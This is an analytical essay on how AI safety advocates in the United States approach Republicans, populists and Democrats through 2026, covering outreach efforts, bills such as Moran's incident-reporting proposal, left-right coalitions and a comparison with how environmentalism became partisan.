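Ball's main premise was that Democrats could not keep a policy narrow. He argued that the Biden administration used almost every government action to advance its other priorities. His example was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide. One passage recommends that companies consult environmental groups, trade associations and many others about matters such as equity and the planet before releasing or using AI. Ball thought that officials who worked this way would never concentrate on technical problems such as alignment, and that they had already led many Republicans to see AI safety as a progressive cause.

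He also drew on the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. On this view, a Republican president would have fewer groups to satisfy when setting up a small technical programme. Ball's evidence about Trump himself was weaker. Trump had expressed worries about AI in interviews and was close to Elon Musk, and his daughter Ivanka had promoted *Situational Awareness*, an essay series about the approach of superintelligence.

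Ball said he was describing an opportunity, not making a prediction. He said Republicans might hire good technical staff and work closely with frontier companies if someone persuaded them that major risks deserved study. He considered catastrophic risk a scientific concern that did not yet justify strict regulation.

His criticism of Democrats has some merit, since Biden's order covered discrimination and jobs as well as dangerous models. But Republicans bring cultural disputes into AI policy too, as Trump did when he told agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models. A broad agenda also gives more groups a reason to support a bill.

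### Recasting projects as national security

Around the same time, effective altruists were circulating advice to present safety projects as ways to strengthen national security and the economy. The reasoning was that these interests would dominate any AI regulation under Trump, so advocates should look for measures that served them as well as safety. Tracking advanced chips, for example, could stop smuggling to China and help the government learn who was able to train large models. Better security at AI companies would protect American trade secrets and make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model.

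The people giving this advice expected Trump to tighten export controls on chips, favour industry self-regulation and avoid treaties devoted to AI safety. They thought the Defense Department might become an important ally. They based these views on the Republican platform and on remarks by people around Trump, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr. on AI treaties and Tulsi Gabbard on arms races. Kennedy's and Gabbard's remarks were weak evidence about future policy, because neither went on to run AI policy.

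The advice was also to avoid new projects that openly conflicted with American security or economic interests as Republicans understood them. Advocates who followed it could ask a developer to guard its models better, but could hardly ask it to stop building them.

### AE Studio's meetings with lawmakers

AE Studio had started meeting Republicans months before the election. Its account, *Making a conservative case for alignment*, describes conversations with members of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers. The company's staff began with technical basics, such as how little developers understand about how their own models work internally. They also gave examples of poor security at AI companies and of Chinese theft of intellectual property.

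They found that lawmakers needed time to absorb all this before hearing any request. After absorbing it, some proposed measures of their own, including more money for the AI Safety Institute and Pentagon planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task).

AE Studio's first premise was that keeping humans in control of AI is a conservative aim, because it preserves what earlier generations built. Another premise was that safety need not slow AI down. Researchers call the performance or time lost in making a model safe an "alignment tax". AE Studio hoped for techniques with a negative tax, which would make models both safer and more useful. It wanted the government to look for them through a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It also predicted that a Republican government would not tolerate large alignment taxes.

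This last point is a serious concession, because companies already have commercial reasons to adopt safety measures that improve their products. The law matters most when a measure would hurt their business. If AE Studio was right about what Republicans would tolerate, its strategy could produce research funding but few of the rules that many advocates want.

AE Studio's account is useful first-hand evidence that Republican offices would listen. But it names no lawmakers and reports no votes, and a politician can agree in a meeting that AI is a big deal without promising anything. As the company acknowledged, it also had an interest in the outcome because it was already doing the kind of research it wanted the government to fund.

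### Miller's appeal at the National Conservatism Conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made a much more radical case at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff. He published his speech in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025).

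Miller believed that advocates had neglected possible allies on the right, and that national conservatives had influence in Washington and would oppose superintelligence if they saw it as a threat to what they loved. He had noticed that many people were oddly unconcerned when he talked about extinction, which they found too distant or speculative, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived.

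He said superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the values of Bay Area companies, parents would lose their jobs and depend on welfare, and young people would prefer artificial partners to human ones. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take American jobs and never assimilate, and he accused developers of building a false god.

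Miller called for an immediate global halt to the development of superintelligence, enforced by strict regulations and treaties. He also wanted a campaign to stigmatise anyone who tried to build it. Unlike Ball and AE Studio, he was asking for binding rules, and very severe ones. As evidence that his approach worked, he reported good questions from the audience, many conversations and several interviews with conservative media. These responses show that people were interested, but not that any official changed position.

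Other speakers shared his suspicion of the industry but usually had different complaints. Senator Josh Hawley spoke about unemployment, Mike Benz about censorship and Rachel Bovard about transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome human limits. Michael Toscano, who works on technology and family policy, argued that beating China was not worth sacrificing a happier future for children and suggested listening to labour unions. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called AI a "bottomless pit" and said he did not want Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, defended the industry and compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers.

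Congress could address many of these concerns without regulating frontier developers, for example by paying to retrain workers or restricting children's chatbots. Critics of Miller's approach also pointed out that a company could win over people who dislike "woke" AI by releasing a model with conservative opinions. Religious people who are concerned about AI do not always want to slow its development either. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that evangelicals object to anything superseding human beings, whom God made in his image. But Woolf also quotes Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly".

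### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 is the best example of conservative opposition changing an outcome. Woolf says that Bannon and others angrily contacted Marsha Blackburn's office before she abandoned her compromise with Ted Cruz. But Miller did not give his talk until two months later, and many Republican opponents had reached their position without help from AI safety advocates. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who wanted Texas to regulate lightly, objected because the moratorium would have undone a child protection law that her legislature had just passed.

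The table compares what each approach sought with what followed.

| Approach | What it sought from Republicans | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Study of major risks and partnerships with developers | Voluntary testing and a federal report on AI risks under way |
| National security advice | Measures that serve both security and safety | Testing for hacking ability, but looser chip exports |
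| AE Studio | A very large alignment research programme | No programme on that scale |
| Miller | A global halt to superintelligence | Opposed by Trump and House Republican leaders |

Ball's expectations have held up best. The Trump administration kept the government's testing centre, and the Action Plan supported research into how models work. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also told Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents. Ball had this kind of study and cooperation in mind, but the hacking abilities and break-ins of 2026 probably did more to cause it than any argument about conservative values.

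Ball has moved towards regulation. He and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later urged Congress to "mandate audits of A.I. developers’ safety claims and processes", according to Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*. Independent experts would do the audits under government oversight. Dossier, a newsletter that opposes the idea, calls it regulatory capture and points out that Buchanan advises Anthropic. His role there is a fair reason to examine the proposal closely, but it does not show that audits would fail. More importantly, Ball, a leading advocate of Republican leadership on AI safety, was asking for something Trump has refused to support.

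The national security advice was right about self-regulation but wrong about chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the money. Chip exports were the subject where security and safety seemed to overlap most, yet Trump was willing to put sales first. The Commerce Department did use export controls against two Anthropic models the following June, but only briefly.

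Individual Republicans have moved further than their party. Several have sponsored binding rules, and Hawley has given researchers a public platform. On September 30, 2026, he chaired a hearing with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo said companies were trying to automate all of AI research and put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Outreach may have helped produce sponsors and hearings, but Congress had not passed any of these Republicans' frontier bills by early December.

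### Moran's case for safety rules

Nathaniel Moran of Texas is probably the best example of a Republican who supports both Trump and binding AI rules. At the end of June 2026 he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require frontier companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. This was several weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the incident cannot explain his interest. In July he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

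Transformer, a publication about AI policy, ran his essay "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely" in its series on the 2028 election, alongside *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* by his Democratic colleague Trahan (2026). His legislative record reflects both aims in his essay's title, winning the AI race and safety. Besides the safety bills, he has co-sponsored three export-control bills, which members could add to the annual defence bill, according to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is* (Irwin, 2026).

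None of his safety proposals requires American companies to train models more slowly. A developer can report a breach or keep a working off switch while still competing with Chinese companies. This makes his position easier for other Republicans to accept than a pause or a licence, and lets them support binding rules without rejecting Trump's aim of winning the race. However, a company could obey all of his rules and still build a system that nobody knew how to control.

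Moran told Irwin that he was considering the SAFE AI bill from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and planned to hire a fellow to work only on AI. Lobbyists described him as quietly pushing Republicans towards safety, but he rejected that description and said lawmakers decide for themselves. He may have good reason to reject it, because Irwin notes that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to Trump, and a member who seems to be working for advocates would lose influence with those colleagues.

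Moran's committee seats limit what he can do. He sits on the tax and ethics committees and on the House's China committee, which cannot send bills to the floor. But members of the China committee have heard the argument about catastrophic risk. Mark Beall, who leads government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, testified to them in June 2025 that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). Nobody can say whether this influenced Moran, but a hearing about China let Beall raise the issue with Republicans who might have skipped one on AI regulation.

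### How much influence the populists have

Critics of the strategy doubt that conservatives who dislike AI have much power. In September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington (Nicastro 2026, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*). That same week, Trump called AI risk a "hoax", and congressional Republicans and Pentagon officials amplified his message. Conservatives who had spent years building an audience could not change the president's mind. Gage lists MAGA populists as one of six factions in AI politics, but not among the three that spent substantial sums on the 2026 elections.

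Advocates also take a risk by relying on a movement that depends so heavily on Trump. If he tells his supporters that AI is good, many of the advocates' new allies may stop speaking out. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had opposed the moratorium, fell out with him over several issues and resigned from Congress in January 2026, which has probably made other Republicans more wary of opposing him.

Defenders of outreach can reply that they don't need to win over the whole party. From January, Democrats will need four Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, and Hawley could plausibly be one of them. The fight over the moratorium also showed that a few determined Republicans can stop a bill their leaders want. This helps advocates who mainly want to prevent preemption, but passing a strict law over Trump's veto would take far more Republicans.

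### Borrowed language

Another objection is that appeals to faith, family or national strength will sound false from people who do not share those commitments. AE Studio agreed. It advised non-conservatives to build relationships around values they actually held, and it wanted more real conservatives to explain AI to lawmakers, "not just people who are kinda pretending to be". That is difficult to do quickly because the field has so few conservatives.

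One way around the shortage is to support people whom conservatives already know. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the group Humans First, has called for guardrails to protect children, workers and national security. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build Republican support for AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). But the group's main known donor is Anthropic, so opponents can easily question the project's sincerity.

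That suspicion is already common. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 many congressional Republicans dismissed the companies' apocalyptic warnings as an attempt to make money. They trusted the technology more than they trusted the largest companies selling it. This distrust is a problem for advocates who encourage populist anger at the industry, because some of the most prominent warnings about catastrophic risk come from people who run or work for AI companies. Someone who concludes that Dario Amodei is a liar has less reason to believe his warnings about AI.

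Miller's talk, by contrast, sounded sincere but attacked other people in AI safety. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, asked how Miller could be building a coalition while listing "rationalists", a community that includes many safety researchers, among the enemies of religion. Conservatives who believed the talk might ignore the people who knew most about the subject. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma, and that technical safety work often helped companies look responsible while they raced ahead. His reply is consistent with wanting a ban, but it would be a poor basis for a coalition supporting independent audits, which need technical experts.

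### The race with China

The most serious objection is that talking about national security strengthens the case for developing AI faster. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development, arguing that China would overtake the United States, according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Brian Babin, a Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, argued in *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026) that winning depends on "smart policy, not government control". Advocates who spend years telling Republicans that AI will decide the contest with China should expect them to refuse to slow it down.

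*America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to* (Laffin, 2026), a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, argues that regulating AI would require a shared morality that Americans have lost. It concludes that the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small. Other conservatives reject this fatalism. *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous*, an opinion article in the same outlet, argues that markets depend on rules and that AI should be no exception.

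Beall tried to use the national security argument to support restraint. He wanted the United States to compete hard with China commercially and militarily but stay open to a narrow agreement on superintelligence if each side could verify what the other was doing. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* similarly argues that anyone who wants to slow frontier development must make a serious effort to ensure that China slows down too. Republicans who distrust China's government can still support such an agreement, just as Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with a Soviet government he distrusted.

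Miller went further and argued that the race was not worth winning. If superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, he reasoned, neither country would gain by cheating on a ban, so the two governments would only have to recognise their shared interest. This argument works only if both governments are nearly certain of disaster. Miller said that most AI safety experts put the risk of extinction at 20% or more. A government that accepted 20% might still gamble on the other 80%, especially if it expected its rival to do so, and would then have a strong reason to cheat.

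How much harm the national security argument does therefore depends on which rule advocates want. The argument suits incident reporting, protection against theft and emergency shutdown powers, because these measures barely affect the speed of development. It is risky when arguing for a pause, because opponents can cite China's progress as a reason to refuse one unless the US and China have an agreement that both can verify. Congress can encourage such an agreement, but the president would have to negotiate it.

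## Whether AI safety can stay nonpartisan

The argument over how to approach conservatives is part of a larger one about whether AI safety should take a political side. Some advocates think it can stay out of party conflict if they are disciplined enough. Others want to build a mass movement of people who are already angry about AI, and some think the left is the obvious place to build it. American environmentalism is a useful comparison because both parties once supported it, but it later became one of the country's most partisan issues.

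### The case for strict neutrality

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay written before the midterms, imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if her views on zoning are correct, people will start to wonder how real the asteroid is.

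The essay accepts that AI safety is political, because advocates want governments to control exports, impose liability on rich companies and sign treaties with rivals. It calls these demands "load-bearing" and opinions on anything else, such as immigration or the Middle East, "hobby politics". An advocate who shares a hobby opinion loses credibility with people who disagree, which harms the whole movement.

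To stay nonpartisan, safety organisations should take no position on other subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps on AI safety grounds. People in public-facing roles should keep their other causes to themselves. The movement should also deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right, because a universal message such as "we don't want everyone to die" won't by itself keep an issue bipartisan.

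Some readers doubted that side causes do much harm. One pointed out that Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, posts about dozens of subjects and still plainly cares about climate change. The essay's author replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own causes by communicating badly.

The first two rules are easy to follow, so they are probably worth following even if the benefit is small. The third is much harder. Public First campaigned on AI and funded candidates from both parties in 2026, but most of its Republican candidates lost. Even a movement that avoids every unnecessary argument can end up with nearly all its congressional allies in one party.

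### The case for a mass coalition

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the spring of 2026, argues that the field has failed because its members talk mostly to each other instead of to ordinary people ("normies"). A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March drew a couple of hundred people at most. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Many people are nonetheless angry about AI, and an NBC poll found that voters' net opinion of it was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

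Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that persuasion would never match the industry's money and influence unless advocates allied with groups that had power of their own. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues symptoms of a deeper problem, that a few investors and executives answer to nobody. The AI populists in Gage's field guide similarly treat near-term harms both as real problems and as a way to recruit people to larger demands about wealth and power.

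Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this would waste the movement's best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He worries that a movement that tries to address everyone's complaints will lose sight of existential risk. Data centre moratoriums and child safety bills can attract supporters, but they aren't necessarily good policy.

A bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez offers support for both sides of the debate. It would ban data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. The ban would give developers a strong reason to accept a federal law. But Congress could end it by passing a law about jobs and electricity prices that barely regulated frontier models. Someone would have to get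 catastrophic risk into the text, which is work the insiders do well.

A mass movement is also harder to control. The Center for AI Safety hired the communicator John Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer counters that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism did not produce a wave of attacks on oil executives.

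### The left as a natural ally

One commenter on the neutrality essay argued that AI safety should stop trying to be neutral, because the left has wanted for years to suppress AI with regulation, while the right mostly wants to help the industry and beat China. The commenter also blamed the movement's aversion to the left for some of its worst results, arguing that safety-minded people who lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives went to work for frontier companies, which then raced each other.

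The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam. People who think the technology doesn't work have little reason to fear losing control of it. The author also named Republicans worried about AI, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, and argued that advocates who expect dangerous systems soon have to work with whoever is in office. The midterms weakened this last argument, but Trump can still veto a bill.

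Progressives disagree among themselves. Jackson (2026), in *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI*, describes an April debate in which some organisers argued for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control, a very different aim from stopping superintelligence. When Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that other critics of the industry regard talk of an AI apocalypse as another form of hype. The word "safety" also causes confusion, because one group uses it to mean preventing extinction and another uses it to mean preventing discrimination.

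An alliance with the left is also different from an alliance with the Democratic Party. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress had opposed. The left could help advocates pressure Democrats like these but could not guarantee their support.

### Joining the two populist wings

The Future of Life Institute has tried to recruit both the populist left and the populist right. In March 2026 Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups announced a declaration of 34 principles, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Their themes include keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable. Few voters would object to any of these principles, which leave the details of a law for later.

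The institute followed this with the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington on September 15. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and that Congress had been asleep under both parties (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Bannon spoke after him and attacked the same "oligarchs".

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology first, then regulate at home. A government could in principle combine the two by using chip controls as leverage to get a treaty. But a treaty would require Washington to trust inspections of Chinese data centres, and people who want to isolate China's industry may never accept that.

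*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. Sanders also said he would introduce his ban on superintelligence with Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. All three are on the left. Bannon brought an audience to the alliance, but he holds no office, so he could not co-sponsor the bill.

Humans First has tried to combine left and right in one organisation. It describes itself as conservative, and its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Tea Party figure, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). But Spitfire News attended an event with a largely liberal audience where all three of the group's speakers had backgrounds in leftist organising. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's podcast, sat at the back. The arrangement lets each side hear from people it trusts,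 but it could fail if supporters feel that the group has hidden its other wing from them.

So far, populists of both parties have cooperated most effectively when they wanted to stop something, such as the moratorium on state AI laws or a local data centre. They can block something together even if their reasons are incompatible, but to pass a law they have to agree on its text.

### The contest over Democrats' policy for 2028

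Democrats are competing to define their party's position on AI before the 2028 presidential election. In December 2025, Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) described a split in the party, with one side wanting to embrace AI to beat China and capture the jobs that come with data centres. By October 2026, Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry, according to Mills and Curi's *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (2026).

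Candidates commit to very little by endorsing a rallying cry. In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they supported Sanders' call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios, 2026). On December 1, Stokel-Walker reported in *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026) that the front-runners had drawn clear dividing lines.

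Several groups want to influence what the candidates say. Alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations launched the American Innovation Policy Forum in July to define a centre-left view of AI, and planned listening sessions around the country, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Tomorrow Together, which had just campaigned against six Republicans, began a project in November to find policies that address voters' worries, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Another group, Who Decides, organises people but doesn't spend money on candidates, according to Gage. Transformer covered the rivalry in December in "The fight to shape Democrats' 2028 AI policy".

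This is awkward for advocates who want to stay neutral. If they keep out, the party's position may cover only data centres and jobs. If they join in, they will help write a platform for one side to use against the other. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* suggests aiming instead for a president who takes the risks seriously "from either party". Advocates could brief candidates in both primaries and publish what each one promises. That would be fair, but it might look partisan if only Democrats promised anything.

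### Whether working with Biden backfired

Some critics trace Republican hostility to AI safety to advocates' choice to work through Biden's White House. Biden's 2023 executive order combined the reporting requirement for frontier models with other Democratic priorities, and Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. These critics think advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties, even if that took longer.

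The best reply is that bipartisan efforts were under way and produced no law. In September 2023 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing for advanced models. Chuck Schumer held a series of Senate forums on AI with two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three colleagues from both sides proposed federal oversight of models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. If advocates had waited for one of these efforts to produce a law, there would have been no reporting requirement and perhaps no federal testing institute. Trump later kept the institute under another name.

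A narrower order might not have lasted either. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions on his first day back in office, many of them unrelated to AI. Still, the critics are right about how Biden packaged the policy. He would have given up very little by putting the frontier rules in a separate order, and Republicans would have had less to attack.

### Persuasion and power

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, made a broader criticism in a talk shortly before the 2024 election. He divided effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the ideas. In the second, they built organisations and gambled on a few very large successes. The third began when the movement became big enough to affect national politics.

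Ngo argued that the habits of the second wave are dangerous in the third, because a movement that shapes regulation can do enormous harm as well as good, while a start-up that fails mostly hurts itself. The movement therefore needs people whom others trust and an understanding of the forces that drive politics. He thought his community was good at imagining the distant future but much worse at thinking about the next twenty years.

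Ngo also saw two fears behind concern about AI. One is anarchy, in which terrorists or small groups use AI to cause mass harm, and the natural remedy is central control. The other is that a few companies or officials will use AI to dominate everyone else, and the remedy is to spread power out. He associated the first fear with Democrats and the second with Republicans and Elon Musk. He wanted laws with checks and balances strong enough for both sides to trust. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, because its emergency orders expire and companies can challenge them in court.

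Ngo's division by party has not held up well. Sanders and Bannon now both talk about concentrated power, and opposition to monopolies has a long history on the American left. This makes a bipartisan law somewhat easier to imagine than it was in 2024.

In a survey of 17 AI safety experts described by Transformer, Ngo said the field had relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He explained that outsiders cannot easily tell whether people who work this way mean what they say or simply want power. McCoy complains that the field has too little power. Both are reasons to build support in public, where outsiders can see who belongs to the movement and what it wants.

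Defenders of expert persuasion can point to results. California's SB 53 grew out of a report by outside experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute met Sanders in February 2026, and by September he was proposing to ban superintelligence. Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. But the Senate's talks on catastrophic risk stalled within two weeks of the briefing, which was on September 16. Experts can give politicians reasons and a well-drafted bill, but they have few ways to punish those who ignore them.

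### Waiting for a disaster

Advocates sometimes assume that a frightening accident will eventually make regulation possible. Ngo expected concern to spread steadily as AI became more powerful, even without a campaign. Critics object to waiting for a disaster because a large enough one might leave no chance to learn from it, and smaller ones may change nothing. The Hugging Face breach, for example, had not led Congress to pass a frontier AI law by December 2026.

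A better version of the idea is for advocates to prepare the law before the accident. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued about oil spill liability since the 1970s, so the bill already had drafts and sponsors. Within seventeen months of the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against the final text, and a Republican president signed it.

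By this standard AI safety advocates are better prepared than they were in 2023, since the House bills contain audits, emergency orders and shutdown powers. But in a crisis, frightened legislators could just as easily increase prison sentences for hackers or put frontier models under military control instead of passing these bills. Whichever party holds power at the time will write the response, so advocates have good reason to know people in both.

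### How environmentalism became partisan

Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and that year only one member of Congress voted against the Clean Air Act. When Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act in 1972 because of its cost, both chambers easily overrode him. In 2024, Jeffrey Heninger, researching for the group AI Impacts, found that environmentalism in the United States had since become unusually partisan compared with other issues, other countries and its own past. He concluded that this was not inevitable.

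| Measure | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | 375–1 | 73–0 |
| Clean Water Act, veto override, 1972 | 247–23 | 52–12 |
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | 401–25 | 89–10 |
| Carbon trading bill, 2009 | 219–212 | No vote |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 220–207 | 51–50 |

The parties split over the environment gradually. Ronald Reagan appointed officials who wanted to cut environmental rules, and in 1984 the Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, made its first presidential endorsement, backing his Democratic opponent. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, still campaigned as an environmentalist in 1988 and signed the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. But during the 1990s, fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks fought limits on carbon emissions, while Al Gore made climate change a Democratic cause. Environmental groups got most of their help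 from Democrats and gave them most of their support, which left Republicans with little to gain by helping these groups.

The neutrality essay says environmentalism became partisan because it threatened industries, its policies resembled what the left already wanted, and its activists took up other progressive causes. The first two explanations fit the dates. The third fits less well, because the parties had split on the environment long before activists like Greta Thunberg, one commenter's example, became famous. Avoiding other causes would probably not have kept environmentalism nonpartisan.

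Partisanship made the environmental movement's victories less secure. No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy, and three years later Republicans cut back many of its tax credits in the same budget package from which the Senate deleted the AI moratorium. The Clean Air Act, which passed with bipartisan support in 1970, has survived every change of government since.

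Ngo draws a different warning from the same history, arguing that environmentalists did great damage when they succeeded, by blocking nuclear power and creating slow reviews that now hold up clean energy. AI safety rules could similarly obstruct the research that makes models safer. This is a fair warning about badly designed laws, but it leaves out the benefits of other environmental laws. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2011 that the benefits of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments would exceed their costs by more than thirty to one.

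### What would carry over to AI

Some of the conditions that divided the parties over climate already exist for AI. A rich industry has a lot to lose and spends heavily on politics. The proposed remedies are regulation and international agreements, which many Republicans distrust. Trump calls AI warnings a "hoax", as he has long called climate change.

AI regulation would burden different people than climate regulation does, though. Limits on carbon raise fuel prices for nearly everyone and threaten jobs in oil and coal states, most of which elect Republicans. Audits of a few frontier developers would do neither. Those companies are based mainly in California, so the politicians with the most to lose locally are often Democrats, as Newsom's veto suggested.

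The AI industry is also more divided than the oil industry was. Anthropic has paid tens of millions of dollars to a group that supports binding rules, and no large oil company did anything similar for carbon limits. This gives advocates money and expertise, but it also makes people suspicious. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in the same survey that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

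AI could also divide people along lines other than party. One commenter on the neutrality essay predicted a split between nationalists and internationalists, roughly the way Bannon and Sanders disagreed about China. If that happens, each party will contain people on both sides, and advocates may find it easier to win votes for domestic audits than for a treaty.

Environmentalists won their most important laws during about twenty years of cooperation between the parties. AI safety advocates have had no such period, and many think they have only a few years before AI becomes much harder to control. A law that one party passed alone might be quicker to get but easier to repeal. Advocates can't get such a law at the federal level before January 2029, because Trump would veto it.

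## Whether party or office predicts support for binding rules

Party is one starting point for AI safety advocates deciding which politicians to approach. By 2026, Democrats in Congress were more critical of AI than Republicans, and Democrats led every state that had enacted a frontier safety law. But a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, and two senior Republicans later helped draft a bill that would have let the government block dangerous models. Politicians' support for binding rules may also depend on the incentives of their office, such as who gets credit for a rule and who bears the burden.

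### Where members of Congress stand

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, tried to record every member's view of AI. Mathur gathered public statements and bills, then classified members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. Members who sponsored a bill for more safeguards usually counted as critical, and those who argued for deregulation to advance AI usually counted as positive. Mathur then emailed every member to check the label. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, which led Mathur to change some labels.

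The available material was enough to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% held the opposite view. This division had grown quickly. At the end of 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats had agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress".

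These labels describe attitudes to AI in general, so they only loosely predict votes on frontier models. For example, an article by Senator Mike Lee of Utah calling for faster permits for AI infrastructure counted as a sign of a positive view. A member of Congress can want both more power plants and independent audits, as Nathaniel Moran of Texas roughly does. A Democrat who is angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on audits.

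The percentages also make the Democrats' position look firmer than it was. Mathur had originally put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their staff objected that the label was too simple. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to a more positive label. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggested that the industry's election spending was affecting members of Congress.

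Party seems to matter less for views about extreme risks. *What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used one AI model to find public statements by members of Congress and another to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, and ideology did not distinguish those who had. The method was rough, as its author admitted, and the scores probably predate the break-ins of summer 2026 because they relied on a model from 2025. Still, the result suggests that party predicts a member's attitude to the AI industry better than it predicts whether they worry about losing control of AI.

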